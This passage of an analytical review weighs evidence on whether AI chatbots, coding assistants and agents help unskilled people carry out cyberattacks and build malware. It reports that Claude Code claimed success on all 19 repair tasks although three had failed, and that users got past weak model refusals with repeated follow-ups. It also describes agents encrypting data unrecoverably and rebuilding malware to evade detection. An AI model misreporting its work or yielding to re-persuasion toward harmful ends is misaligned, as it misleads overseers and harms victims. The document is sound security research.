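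RAND's main measure was how many people completed each of three attack chains, each a series of steps that makes up a whole operation. Aguirre and colleagues found that AI's effect on completion rates was generally not statistically significant at any skill level. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among technical participants. Almost nobody completed the harder chains, with or without AI.

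A statistically insignificant result in a trial of this size doesn't rule out a useful amount of help. If 78 of the participants were novices, half of them had AI, and 30% of those without it completed the easiest chain, an observed gain of 18 points would have a 95% interval of roughly −3 to 39 points. If the true gain were 18 points, such a trial would detect it only about 38% of the time. The difference between novices and technical participants is even less certain, and Aguirre and colleagues call the evidence for it limited.

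The failures on the harder chains are more informative because they put an upper bound on how often people with AI could succeed. For instance, if two of the 78 or so people with AI had completed a chain, the true completion rate would very probably be below 10%. AI might still have made a tiny chance of success several times larger, but 2025 chatbots clearly didn't turn most participants into capable attackers.

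### Help with getting started

AI helped novices most with the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift and think the models gave people basic skills, the motivation to continue, or both. If AI had instead improved "execution", it would have helped at every step.

*Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (Schachner and Wachter, 2026) is a case study of a student who had never tried hacking and used an AI agent framework on contest challenges for almost a year. The framework made it easier to begin by giving her an overview of the field and a structure for her attempts, which is mostly help with planning. But she was one of the paper's two authors and had about six years of experience operating computer systems, so complete beginners might find it harder.

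AI help with getting started doesn't produce a successful attack on its own, but it could increase the number of attackers over time if people who would have given up in the first hour keep going and learn the rest.

Refusals reduced the help that participants got in RAND's trial. Half of those with AI had a model refuse to answer at least once, and 40% of that half, or about a fifth of everyone with AI, needed three or more follow-ups to get an answer. The trial tested models with their safeguards on, so the uplift it measured may be less than the same models could give without them.

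Novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI than without it, compared with 1.4 times for technical participants. These differences were also not statistically significant. They could understate the speedup because they include only people who finished, and AI may have helped some slower people finish who would otherwise have failed.

### Progress that falls short of a finished attack

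*Script Kiddie Uplift*, a paper for a 2026 workshop at the machine-learning conference ICLR, found clearer signs of help by counting steps instead of completed attacks. Che, Poveda and colleagues built a benchmark of eight tasks that a low-skilled attacker might realistically try, and experts checked that each step was feasible. The researchers first tested 10 models from mid-2025, and most produced complete, working code.

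The researchers then recruited 38 novices, who made 101 attempts at the tasks, some with AI-generated code and others with only the internet. Participants with the code completed 0.88 more steps on average (95% interval 0.16 to 1.71) and did better than the internet-only group on seven of the eight tasks. The researchers had already worked out the steps of each task and provided the help as code, so the study mainly tests building and is weaker evidence about whether a novice could plan an attack.

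A second analysis, which combined the results for the eight tasks, was less conclusive. It estimated a 59% chance that a randomly chosen participant with the code would outperform one without it, where 50% would mean no benefit. The interval ran from 46% to 72%. Che and colleagues think eight tasks were probably too few for this analysis to detect the effect.

Among people who completed tasks both with and without the code, those below the 60th percentile closed an average of 47% of the gap to the top performers. This agrees with the larger gains among novices in RAND's trial. Some of the improvement may be a statistical artifact, though. If the researchers ranked people by their unaided scores, the lower group would include some who had a bad day and would tend to do better next time even without the code.

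The two studies are compatible, because AI can modestly improve performance at each step without noticeably raising the number of attackers who finish. Suppose an attack has eight steps and ends at the first failure. If AI raises the chance of passing each step from 60% to 70%, the average attacker gets about 0.7 steps further, but the share who finish rises only from 1.7% to 5.8%. A trial would need more than 300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that rise. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues found a similar pattern.

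For the public, the share of attackers who finish matters more than the average number of steps they complete. But a null result could quickly become outdated. In this example, if better models raised the chance of passing each step from 70% to 95%, 66% of attackers would finish.

### When an agent takes over

A chatbot depends on its user to describe the problem, run the code and report what happened, while an agent does these things itself. Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, compared the two at a 24-hour university contest with 17 new challenges. They gave 41 of the 95 contestants a chat assistant based on three Claude models. They also ran four autonomous agents on the same challenges, pairing each agent with each of the three models.

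The best agent earned 4,900 of 7,700 points, enough for second place among the human teams, and cost under $100 in model use. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 would have come third. The contestants had access to the same model, so its ability can't explain why most teams scored lower. Tang and colleagues blame poor instructions and missing context. A novice who pastes half an error message into a chat may get bad advice, while an agent can read the whole message and try again.

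These scores somewhat overstate the agents' typical performance. The second-place result was the best of 12 combinations, and each agent had up to three attempts at each challenge. On average, the four agents solved 49% of the challenges with Sonnet 4.5 and 15% with the weaker Haiku 3.5.

Still, Claude Code solved 8 of the 17 challenges with Opus 4.1, one of the models in RAND's trial. Participants might therefore have done considerably better by handing the work to an agent, even without a newer model.

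RAND later ran Claude Code on its own challenges, using Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. RAND reports that the agent solved every challenge, each in less than an hour, for under $20 in total. The researchers gave it simple instructions that contained no meaningful security knowledge and intervened only when a process hung. On these challenges, at least, the agent did the planning and building and nearly all of the checking.

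The retest changed both the models and the way people used them, so it doesn't show how much each contributed. One model also saved time and money by using progress another model had already made on a target, so some of the times and costs may be too low for an attacker starting from scratch. But even if a fresh attack took several times as long, it would still fit within the eight hours that weren't enough for most people in the trial.

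The episode also shows that studies of people can be out of date by the time they are published. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* that safety research should concentrate on measuring uplift. RAND's trial measured it, which tests of models alone can't do. But the trial ended in January 2026 and was published in May, by which time publicly available agents could already solve challenges that its participants couldn't.

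### Who notices the mistakes

People at the university contest checked very little of what the AI assistant suggested. Before the contest, most said they preferred to understand code or commands from an AI before running them, but they rejected fewer than 1% of the assistant's commands. The median time between a suggestion and their reply with the result was 23 seconds. Even those with a lot of expertise behaved this way. The person who wrote the challenges reviewed some of the conversations and thought that people were often just passing messages between the AI and the computer.

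Weaker players also got stuck more often. On hard challenges, people with little security knowledge kept working on approaches that could not succeed. Some of the lowest-scoring teams repeatedly gave the assistant the whole challenge, hoping for a better answer. This worked 13% of the time, compared with 27% for novices' efforts overall.

Skill in using AI seemed to make up for some of the missing security knowledge. Among contestants who reported little expertise in either, 85% solved at most one challenge, while 91% of those with little security expertise but a lot of AI expertise solved more than one. But Tang and colleagues measured AI expertise by how many security challenges people had already solved with AI. Someone who had solved more than five wasn't really a beginner at hacking, which weakens the result as evidence about true novices.

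An expert could still improve on the best agent. Its developers later solved two of the five challenges it had failed by letting a person watch and occasionally intervene. This raised its score to 5,700, which would have won the contest. In one, the agent had used up its budget trying to launch a program that could not run in its environment. A person with relevant experience saw that this would not work and suggested a different approach, and the agent did most of the remaining work.

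This suggests that checking was the expertise AI replaced least well in 2025. That may already be changing, since the Astra models recovered from their own errors in AISI's Zero Energy exercise. If an agent can recognize a dead end, it matters much less that a novice can't.

### Whether the null result still holds

The best argument for still taking RAND's null result seriously is that its retest included no novices. The researchers running Claude Code knew that every challenge had a solution and could tell when a process had hung. A beginner might fail to install the software, give up after a refusal or believe a false report of success.

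There is also some evidence that weaker hackers don't use tools that could help them. Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* reports on a 2026 contest run by the company Hack The Box, in which 17 of the top 25 finishers used AI agents. Most of the weaker teams didn't, and they failed to catch up with the stronger ones. But because teams chose whether to use agents, the results are weak evidence of how much agents would have helped the weaker teams.

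Hack The Box's NeuroGrid contest produced results for 120 teams using AI agents and 958 human-only teams. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* (2026) reports that about 73% of the AI teams solved at least one challenge, compared with 46% of the human-only teams. The AI teams' solve rate was 3.2 times as high overall, but only 1.69 times as high among the top 5% of teams. Teams chose whether to use AI, so those that did may already have been more skilled or more motivated.

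The ratios also exaggerate how much AI narrows the gap between weak and strong teams. A strong team that goes from 20 solved challenges to 30 improves its score by only half, but it gains five times as many solutions as a weak team that triples its score from one to three. Weaker AI teams at NeuroGrid were 12.5% slower than comparable human teams and often got stuck in unproductive loops, according to SecurityBrief US's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026).

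Evidence from outside these studies suggests that AI is helping unskilled attackers more over time. CyLab Academy's *Skill or Shortcut* finds that, in competition logs from 2023 to 2026, players solved challenges faster and participated more in categories where novices had rarely succeeded. It identifies AI as the most plausible main cause, though logs alone can't prove this. In at least one criminal case, a low-skilled attacker used coding agents to breach at least 14 companies, as reported in Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026).

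RAND's null result is therefore best read as a finding about people using the chatbots of 2025. Novices with the agents of late 2026 would probably complete far more of the same challenges, if they could get an agent running and the provider didn't stop them. Their chances against a defended company are much less certain, because RAND's targets were passive. RAND now recommends tests with defenders who can detect and respond to an attack.

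## Coding assistants as builders of harmful software

Participants in these trials needed code that worked once on a prepared target, whereas a criminal operation needs software that keeps working on many targets. Building such software used to require a programmer, but coding assistants such as Claude Code and Codex can now do most of the programming. Since 2025, investigators have recovered enough of criminals' files to compare the criminals' requests to these assistants with the results.

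### Stating an outcome instead of writing a program

Suppose the accountant with the invoice system asks a coding assistant for a program that copies invoices from a mailbox into a database. The assistant inspects the computer, writes the code and runs it. If the mailbox rejects the connection, the assistant reads the error message, changes the code and tries again. The accountant may never look at the code. Programmers call this way of working *vibe coding*.

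With a coding assistant, the builder no longer has to write code, connect separate tools or do routine debugging, but still has to choose the goal, judge the results and run the operation. For a criminal, running the operation includes finding targets, keeping servers online and getting paid.

Users still have to do some debugging, because many faults produce no error message. A program that counts every rejected email as delivered will run without an error, so someone has to notice that the total is implausible. That takes knowledge of email more than knowledge of programming. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, contrast vibe coding with "vibe engineering", in which an experienced user directs the assistant in small steps. They think this may limit *technical debt*, the build-up of shortcuts and muddled code that makes a program harder to change later.

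### What criminals left in their logs

The most detailed evidence comes from a study published in August 2026 by Talos, the security research group at the technology company Cisco. The group studied files that coding assistants had left on their users' computers, including logs of what people had typed. According to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026), the users had exposed these files online through their own security mistakes.

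The users' abilities varied widely. At the low end, one person wanted software for flooding websites with traffic and seemed not to understand how the resulting program worked. At the high end, a group had built a toolkit that could break into organisations and keep access to them without human help. Talos concludes that a person's existing skill largely determines what they can do with AI. Novices produced malicious programs that technically worked but did little, and struggled to improve them.

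Two users looking for software flaws illustrate the difference. The first, who appeared to be a legitimate researcher, gave the assistant a list of permitted targets, the payment for each class of flaw and rules for confirming a finding, and got more than 40 documented findings, each with a draft report. The second asked for critical flaws of every kind at once, told the assistant to use as few tokens as possible and grew frustrated without suggesting where to look. Talos expects reports from people like the second user to have little value, although it doesn't say how many of the first user's findings earned a payment.

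Such cases are imperfect evidence that skill determines results, because Talos had to infer people's skill from the same files that showed how well they had done. Someone whose software works well will look more skilled, so the method may produce part of the link between skill and results.

The sample is also skewed towards careless people. If skilled criminals tend to be more careful, Talos will have seen too few of them and may underestimate what AI adds to their work. Novices who gave up after an hour would also have left little to find. Talos chose its cases to show the breadth of what it had collected and doesn't say how common each type was. The study is therefore good evidence of how people build harmful software with AI, but not of what share of them succeed.

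### Two platforms that worked badly

In one of Talos's cases, a bulk-mail operator wanted to find out which of tens of millions of email addresses were still in use. The operator understood how email providers treat large senders and supplied several design ideas, but was not a proficient programmer. The coding assistant became the project's main developer and also ran its servers. Often the operator described the desired result and left the assistant to choose a method, make the changes and check them.

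The resulting platform sent mail but kept failing. Throughout the recorded period, its messages failed a standard check of the sender's identity, and Gmail eventually limited how many it would accept. The platform also queued far more mail than it could deliver, and its dashboards sometimes loaded endlessly or crashed. The assistant spent a substantial part of the sessions fixing problems its own earlier changes had caused.

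The operator's knowledge of email partly made up for this. The operator noticed that some of the platform's statistics on rejected messages were implausible and told the assistant to investigate. A complete beginner might have believed them. Talos judges that AI significantly expanded what this person could do, even though the platform was never reliable.

In the other case, an operator who was probably a French speaker collected passwords and access keys from other people's servers. This person used AI to turn published research on a flaw in website software into an automated system. Talos found that the system had inaccurate labels, brittle logic for detecting vulnerable sites, duplicated code and features that didn't work as described. It saw no sign that the operator could discover new flaws or write expert attack code.

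The system nonetheless collected data from 54 of the 9,180 servers on its target list, or about one in 170. Many of the servers may not have had the flaw, so this ratio doesn't show how often the software failed. The operator's notes also listed 138 working configurations for sending email through other people's accounts.

Only the tool and its supporting files survive in this case, so without the conversations it is hard to tell whether the faults came from the assistant, vague instructions or code the operator copied from elsewhere. The mail platform is better evidence about the assistant, because the logs show the assistant making changes and then repairing them.

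### Faults and upkeep

In the formula for cost per success, a coding assistant mainly lowers F, the cost of building the pipeline. It may lower M, the cost of upkeep, by less, because nobody fully understands the code. Suppose a programmer would charge $30,000 to build a tool and $500 a month to maintain it. With an assistant, the tool would cost $1,000 to build and $2,000 a month to maintain, counting tokens and the operator's time. The assistant's version would be cheaper overall for the first 19 months, and many criminal tools become useless sooner than that.

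Technical debt is a bigger problem for someone who sells or rents out software than for someone who uses it for a few weeks. Hughes and colleagues expect it to matter most in products and shared infrastructure that have to stay stable. On the cybercrime forums they studied, complaints about technical debt in AI projects became much more common after January 2026, when use of Claude for coding rose sharply there.

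Operators who can't repair the code themselves need the assistant to keep cooperating. The person who wanted to flood websites got a basic tool and already seemed to control nearly 2,000 internet-connected televisions that could carry out the attack. The model then began to resist further requests. Talos observed that the person had to persuade it again for every repair, although the models' refusals were generally weak. A programmer could have finished the tool alone.

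Skilled operators can use AI to maintain harmful software as well as build it. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic describes a group whose methods and targets were consistent with Russian state espionage. The group's AI agents checked whether security products had detected its malicious software and, if so, rebuilt the software until it was no longer detected. People stepped in mainly to refine the process. The agents took over repairs that used to slow attackers down, but people who knew what to monitor had designed the system.

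Faults in criminal software can make the damage to its victims worse. ITPro's *It's a marker of where extortion tradecraft is heading* reports on an attack in which an AI agent encrypted a company's database and wrote a ransom note. The company could not have recovered its data even by paying, because the encryption key was essentially random. The payment address in the note often appears as an example in explanatory texts, so the model may have reproduced it from its training data. These faults could also have cost the attacker the ransom.

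The same agent handled a routine error well, fixing a failed login in 31 seconds. But a person had set up the infrastructure, found the first password and chosen the victim. Baciu's *3AM Hits European Schools* also describes a ransomware attack that combined a human operator with an AI agent. In both cases, AI went beyond building software and carried out part of the attack, but a person was still needed to run the operation.

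### The ransomware seller of 2025

An early case suggested that AI could let someone with little technical ability supply criminal tools. Anthropic (2025) reported in August that a person in the United Kingdom had used Claude to develop ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until they pay. The seller had been active on criminal forums since at least January and charged $400 for the basic program, $800 for a kit with a control panel, and $1,200 for a tool for hiding programs from antivirus software.

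Anthropic says that the seller had only basic coding skills and apparently could not have built or repaired the software's main components without Claude. The product improved as the seller continued to direct the work. This is stronger evidence of lower barriers than a single working script from a novice would be, because the seller offered a range of products that would previously have required knowledge of encryption and the inner workings of Windows.

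Anthropic inferred the seller's dependence on Claude from how the seller used it, but someone who asks for help with a task may still be able to do it more slowly alone. Anthropic also gives no figures for sales or victims, so it is unclear whether customers found the product useful. If the product did work, buyers needed even less skill than the seller, and one person using a coding assistant could have supplied many attackers.

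The same report describes a Russian-speaking developer who understood Windows well but relied heavily on Claude to write malware. Samples appeared on VirusTotal, a public service for checking suspicious files, within two hours of Claude producing the code. Heavy reliance on an assistant is therefore weak evidence of low skill, since experts may delegate work they could do themselves.

### Later evidence from other investigators

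Amazon's investigators later found a clearer example of a low-skilled attacker reaching many victims. *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (AWS, 2026) describes a Russian-speaking person or small group that broke into more than 600 network security devices in over 55 countries between 11 January and 18 February 2026. They used at least two commercial AI services to plan the work and write their tools. AWS says that so much custom software would normally suggest a well-resourced development team.

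The attackers got in through weak passwords and exposed login pages, without exploiting any flaws in the devices. Inside some organisations, they took over the systems that manage staff accounts. But their tools failed in unusual situations, and they couldn't debug a failed attack or adapt when conditions differed from the AI's plan. They mostly failed at anything beyond the simplest automated attacks and moved on when a target was well defended. AWS rates their technical ability as low to medium, so they weren't complete beginners. Like Talos, AWS could study the attackers closely because they had left their files exposed.

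Experienced criminals use assistants too. IBM's *A Slopoly start to AI-enhanced ransomware attacks* (2026) examines a program, probably written by AI, that an established ransomware group used in early 2026. IBM calls the program unspectacular and found that one of its functions did nothing, but it helped the group keep access to a server for more than a week. The group already had its own malicious software, so it probably gained speed from AI rather than a new ability.

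An IBM analyst quoted in IT Brew's *AI-generated malware off to a sloppy start for ransomware actors, IBM says* (2026) considers the program's poor quality "likely temporary". An analyst at the security company Huntress told IT Brew that AI could write effective scripts, but that attackers still had to tune more complex malicious programs a lot.

Hughes and colleagues provide the best evidence to set against these individual cases, because they studied a whole community. They collected 97,895 AI-related discussion threads from cybercrime forums, dating from November 2022 to December 2025, and read about 3,200 closely. They later extended the collection to July 2026. Assistants mostly saved time for people who could already program, while novices got more use from ready-made scripts. Even after Claude surged in popularity in 2026, newcomers complained that they couldn't get anything useful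 out of it without expertise.

This finding is also limited because it comes from open forums, which reveal little about private groups, and because people with a profitable method have reason to keep quiet. Hughes and colleagues reply that if the tools were transforming hacking, sellers would probably have started offering related products and services on the forums. Hacker culture may also bias what people write. Hughes and colleagues note that forum members want technical skill to remain important, so when members claim that novices can't benefit from AI, they may partly be defending their own status.

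### Lowering the floor or multiplying the skilled

This evidence may show that assistants lower the skill needed to get something working. Anthropic takes this view in its September 2026 report, writing that sophisticated attacks "no longer require sophisticated attackers". It also says that its published cases are notable rather than typical. Alternatively, the evidence may show that assistants mainly increase what skilled people can do, which is closer to the conclusions of Talos and of Hughes and colleagues.

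If assistants reduce the skill needed to build harmful software, more harm should come from people with no history of serious attacks. These people would mostly attack poorly defended targets, and investigators could no longer assume that a sophisticated tool came from an experienced group. If assistants mainly make skilled attackers more effective, existing groups should cause most of the additional harm by attacking more victims or better-defended ones, while newcomers would keep trying the tools and giving up.

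The evidence from forum studies and attack investigations conflicts less than it seems to. Suppose 10,000 novices try to build criminal software with an assistant and 1% succeed. A study of forums would find mostly disappointment, while investigators of actual attacks would encounter some of the 100 who succeeded. Even when an AI-written program works, the assistant may have added little if the novice could already download a similar script.

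Talos's descriptions suggest that the largest gains may go to people between the two extremes. It rated four operators' programming separately from their skill in running the operation:

| Operator | Skill in running the operation | Programming skill | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bulk mail | Intermediate to advanced | Novice to intermediate | Working platform with persistent faults |
| Credential harvesting | Intermediate | Novice to intermediate | Data from 54 targets |
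| Cryptocurrency mining | Intermediate | Novice to intermediate | Up to 582 machines mining at once |
| Security testing | Junior to intermediate | Lower than security skill | About 1.9 million passwords tried, none successful |

The mining case is weaker evidence than the others because the recovered conversations show AI helping to run the operator's servers but don't directly connect AI to the mining software. Still, all four people knew more about their line of work than about programming. An assistant supplied much of the programming knowledge they lacked, while their own knowledge helped them choose goals and, at least in the mail case, recognise bad results.

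If this pattern holds more widely, many of the new attackers will be spammers, fraudsters and junior technical workers who could never write their own tools, and fewer will be complete beginners. The new attackers would do most of their damage to organisations with weak passwords and unpatched software, while experienced groups would remain the main threat to well-defended ones. Spammers, fraudsters and junior technical workers could lose some of their advantage over complete beginners if assistants get better at noticing implausible results, which is one of the main things their experience now helps them do.

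## Whether general-purpose agent software replaces purpose-built systems

The criminals in these cases used coding assistants to build attack tools. They may not always need such tools, because the assistant may be able to carry out the attack itself. If general-purpose agent software like this works nearly as well for attacks as a purpose-built system, the difficulty of designing a pipeline will stop few people. Researchers have started to compare the two by running them on the same tasks with the same or similar models.

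### What a bespoke harness adds

In both Claude Code and Codex, the model chooses an action, the software runs it and returns the result, and this loop repeats until the model decides that the job is done. *A Systematic Study of LLM-Based Architectures for Automated Patching* (Xu, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) describes two other parts of Claude Code. One summarises earlier work so that a long session does not exceed the amount of text the model can process at once. The other checks each action against the user's permissions and runs dependent actions in the right order. The model makes most of the decisions, and the software around it mainly carries them out.

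Nothing in this loop is specific to security, but it suits attacks on websites. Dhakal, Neupane and Chaudhary (2026) point out in *Baselines Before Architecture* that much of the work in such attacks is ordinary programming, in which a script sends a request, reads the reply and tries a variation.

A purpose-built harness adds parts that its designers think an attack needs. A planner breaks the job into steps, and separate roles divide those steps among several agents. Structured memory keeps track of details the system has found, such as passwords. A search procedure compares possible lines of attack and abandons the weak ones, and a verification step requires proof that an attack worked. The MAPTA system, for example, has one role for coordination, one for doing the work in an isolated environment and one for validating each finding with a working demonstration. Another system, PentestGPT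 V2, has 38 specialised tools, estimates each task's difficulty and searches a tree of possible attacks.

Designers often test a new system with a newer model than earlier systems had, so a higher score may come from the model rather than the design. The *architecture residual* helps separate the two. It is a bespoke system's score minus that of a general-purpose agent harness running a comparable model. If a bespoke system solves 80% of a set of tasks and Codex solves 70% with the same model, the residual is 10 percentage points. A negative residual means the general-purpose harness did better. Dhakal and colleagues treat systems within 5 points of each other as practically comparable and a residual above 15 points as a substantial advantage.

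### Results on 104 web challenges

Dhakal and colleagues used 104 deliberately vulnerable web applications from the security company XBOW, covering 26 kinds of flaw. Each application hides a flag, as in a capture-the-flag contest. They planted a new flag for every run so that a model couldn't repeat one from its training data. They first ran three unmodified coding agents (Codex, OpenCode and Pi) with GPT-5 and a limit of $0.75 per challenge. Codex did best, so they compared its results with the published scores of MAPTA and PentestGPT V2, and also ran it with newer models. They ran Codex on the whole set twice with each model.

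| Harness and model | Average solved | Solved in at least one of two passes | Cost per solved challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5 | 67.3% | 77.9% | $0.40 |
| MAPTA, GPT-5 | 76.9% | – | $0.27 |
| Codex, GPT-5.2 | 79.8% | 88.5% | $0.61 |
| PentestGPT V2, GPT-5.2 | 85.0% | – | – |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 92.3% | 95.2% | $0.72 |

The residual was 9.6 points for MAPTA and 5.2 for PentestGPT V2. The designers' work seems to have helped, but Codex achieved most of the same performance without it. Over two passes, Codex also solved more challenges than either purpose-built system did in its published results.

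Changing the model made a bigger difference than changing the harness. Moving from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 raised Codex's average by 25 points. The higher spending limit with GPT-5.5 explains only part of the gain, because Codex solved 89 challenges for no more than $0.75 each. Codex's 92.3% with GPT-5.5 also slightly exceeds the 91% that PentestGPT V2 reported with another advanced model, Claude Opus 4.5.

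Dhakal and colleagues found that adding security instructions made Codex worse. With GPT-5, it solved an average of 67.3% of challenges without the instructions, 58.7% with one set and 61.5% with a second, while the cost per pass rose by more than 15%. Chance may explain part of the second set's lower score, since its two passes solved 60 and 68 challenges. Still, a user evidently didn't need to know how a security tester would phrase the request. The same was true when RAND ran Claude Code on its own challenges.

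These results count against the premise that dangerous capabilities come only from pipelines people designed. They don't refute it, because solving a challenge falls far short of damaging a real organisation.

### What a solved challenge costs

With GPT-5, Codex spent an average of $0.266 per challenge attempted and solved 67.3% of them, which works out to $0.40 per solved challenge. With GPT-5.5, it spent $0.669 per attempt and solved 92.3%, or $0.72 per solved challenge. MAPTA's published figures work out to $0.27 per solved challenge with GPT-5, about a third less than Codex with the same model.

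Dhakal and colleagues attribute MAPTA's saving to planning that wastes less effort. A failed Codex run with GPT-5 cost $0.505 on average and a successful one $0.150, so a harness that stops failing attempts early can save a lot. The PentestGPT V2 paper gives only a median cost per task ($0.18), which a few expensive failures would barely affect, so the same comparison isn't possible there.

The saving is far too small to repay the cost of designing a harness. If a system like MAPTA cost $50,000 to build and saved $0.13 per success, its builder would need more than 380,000 successes to break even. A purpose-built harness is worth building mainly if it can do things that a general-purpose one can't, or if it needs fewer attempts to succeed.

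OpenCode, a general-purpose agent, had the lowest cost per solved challenge among the systems with enough data to calculate it, at about $0.21 with GPT-5. It solved only 53.4% of the challenges, but it stopped earlier on many failed attempts. This trade-off would suit an attacker with many similar targets.

### How reliable the residuals are

Codex with GPT-5 solved 70 challenges in each of two passes. It solved 59 challenges both times and another 22 only once. If the bespoke systems vary as much between runs, and each published score comes from a single run, the 95% interval is about 2 to 17 points for MAPTA's residual and −2 to 12 points for PentestGPT V2's. MAPTA's advantage is therefore probably real, but PentestGPT V2's could be due to chance.

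The residual also depends heavily on which general-purpose harness is the baseline. Pi averaged 50.0% with GPT-5, so MAPTA's residual would have been 26.9 points against Pi and 23.5 against OpenCode. Codex leads both by more than MAPTA leads Codex. Harness engineering still matters, but OpenAI has already done much of it in a product that anyone can install. Codex may also have had an advantage because OpenAI makes the GPT models used in the comparison.

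Dhakal and colleagues compared Codex with the bespoke systems' published scores instead of rerunning those systems. They also had to repair about 40 of the applications, so the systems may not have faced exactly the same test. And because the challenges are public, models may have learned how to solve them during training, even though the flags were new. This is a bigger problem for the 25-point gain from newer models than for the residuals, which compare harnesses running much the same model.

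Nobody was defending the applications, so a failed attempt only used up tokens. Avoiding detection would not have improved a bespoke harness's results. The bespoke system's remaining advantage could therefore be much larger against a monitored target, or it could be negative if that system was easier to detect.

### Tasks on which bespoke harnesses did much better

Two studies of related tasks offer more support for purpose-built systems. *ExploreRepair* (Tran, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for repairing software flaws about which little is known. The system receives a program's source code and a hint about the flaw's location, but no description or demonstration of the flaw. Three agents investigate separately. One traces how parts of the program connect, another works out what the programmers intended, and the third tries to write a test that exposes the flaw. Other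 agents then combine their findings and patches into a single repair.

With GPT-5.6-Luna, ExploreRepair repaired 39.6% of 169 flaws and Codex repaired 34.3%, a gap of 5.3 points. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the gap was 27.8 points (71.6% to 43.8%). Tran and colleagues also tested a single agent without the specialised parts, and it repaired 57.4% of the flaws with DeepSeek. About half of the larger gap may therefore exist because Codex works badly with DeepSeek's model. ExploreRepair beat the single agent by 14.2 points with DeepSeek and 7.1 points with Luna.

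ExploreRepair also makes several attempts at each flaw. With DeepSeek, at least one of its three investigating agents succeeded on 72.2% of the flaws, almost the same as the full system's score. Someone could run Codex three times too, but would then have to choose the right patch without seeing the results of the hidden tests. ExploreRepair's design seems to help most with choosing the patch.

Specialisation doesn't always help, though. EvoRepair, an earlier purpose-built system, scored below the plain agent with both models. The comparison is somewhat unfair because Tran and colleagues had removed the demonstrations and test feedback that EvoRepair was designed to use.

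Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CHAINAGENT*, compared Codex with a bespoke system that looks for flaws an attacker could combine. They studied 386 real attack chains to learn how flaws tend to fit together and built that knowledge into the system. They then ran both harnesses on 15 web applications:

| Model | Flaws found by Codex | Flaws found by ChainAgent | Tokens used by Codex | Tokens used by ChainAgent |
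|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 58 | 136 | 218 million | 447 million |
| Qwen-3.8-Flash | 121 | 132 | 172 million | 1,417 million |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 46 | 124 | 110 million | 888 million |

ChainAgent found more flaws than Codex with every model, but it used two to eight times as many tokens. Codex used far fewer tokens per flaw than ChainAgent with Qwen and GLM, and slightly more with DeepSeek. Wang and colleagues say that Codex stops too early. The comparison therefore reflects both what Codex can find and how long it keeps looking, and a user might close some of the gap by telling it to continue.

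Extra tokens probably don't explain ChainAgent's whole advantage. With DeepSeek, ChainAgent identified 185 correct links on routes to the attacker's goal, while Codex identified 42. When Wang and colleagues removed the part of ChainAgent that models how one flaw can lead to another, it still found 89 flaws but only 12 of those links. This suggests the design helped more with planning how to use the flaws than with finding them.

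### Tasks on which general-purpose harnesses did better

Xu and colleagues got the opposite result on 19 flaws in Java programs from the AI Cyber Challenge. Every system received a demonstration of the flaw and tests of the program's normal behaviour, so it could check its patches as it worked. Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.5, repaired 16 of the 19. With the same model, a single agent designed for patching repaired 13, a fixed workflow 10 and a team of specialised agents 8. The best purpose-built result with GPT-5 was also 13. The residual for the best purpose-built design was about −16 percentage points, a difference of only three flaws.

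Xu and colleagues nonetheless conclude that no single architecture consistently dominates. The patching systems generally used fewer tokens, and some repaired flaws that Claude Code missed. Claude Code had the highest success rate, but it reported success on all 19 tasks, and the researchers discovered its three failures only by running the full tests themselves.

*PatchBench* (2026) supports the same conclusion with a larger sample of 213 repair tasks. Three systems from the AI Cyber Challenge did worse than general-purpose agents running the same model. The best of the three, the winning team's Atlantis, solved 48.4% of the tasks. Its patches stopped the demonstrated attack in 92.0% of tasks, but many of them were not correct repairs.

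One likely reason is that Atlantis is out of date. *PatchBench* notes that Atlantis includes components built for earlier models, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Components that made up for an older model's weaknesses may only restrict a newer one. According to *PatchBench*, Atlantis's developers later found that general-purpose agents with the best models were good at repairing the software flaws used in the contest, and that the choice of model mattered more than the choice of framework.

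### Whether weaker models need more engineering

The results may be mixed because custom engineering matters most with weaker or cheaper models, while a strong model can plan, remember and check its work without help. If so, the expertise barrier would fall as models improve, but it would remain higher for anyone who could only use a cheap one.

The web challenges seem to support this, because the residual fell from 9.6 points with GPT-5 to 5.2 with GPT-5.2. But those residuals belong to different bespoke systems, and a better model leaves less room for improvement. With GPT-5.5, no harness could have beaten Codex by more than 7.7 points. A fairer measure is the residual as a share of the tasks that Codex failed:

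| Tasks | Model | Codex | Bespoke harness | Residual as a share of Codex's failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web challenges | GPT-5 | 67.3% | 76.9% | 29% |
| Web challenges | GPT-5.2 | 79.8% | 85.0% | 26% |
| Flaw repair | GPT-5.6-Luna | 34.3% | 39.6% | 8% |
| Flaw repair | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 43.8% | 71.6% | 49% |

On this measure, the benefit hardly changed between GPT-5 and GPT-5.2. The repair results contradict the hypothesis, because ExploreRepair helped DeepSeek's model more than it helped Luna, even though DeepSeek's model scored higher on these flaws in every harness Tran and colleagues tried. ExploreRepair's lead over the plain agent was also larger with DeepSeek's model, so a poor match between Codex and that model can't fully explain the result.

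Wang and colleagues' results are ambiguous. ChainAgent's advantage was smallest with Qwen, the model that did best in Codex, which fits the hypothesis. But Codex found only 33 flaws with GPT-5.4, the model OpenAI recommends for it, and there is no ChainAgent result with GPT-5.4 for comparison. ChainAgent found between 124 and 136 flaws with each of its three models, so it may mainly make results less dependent on the model.

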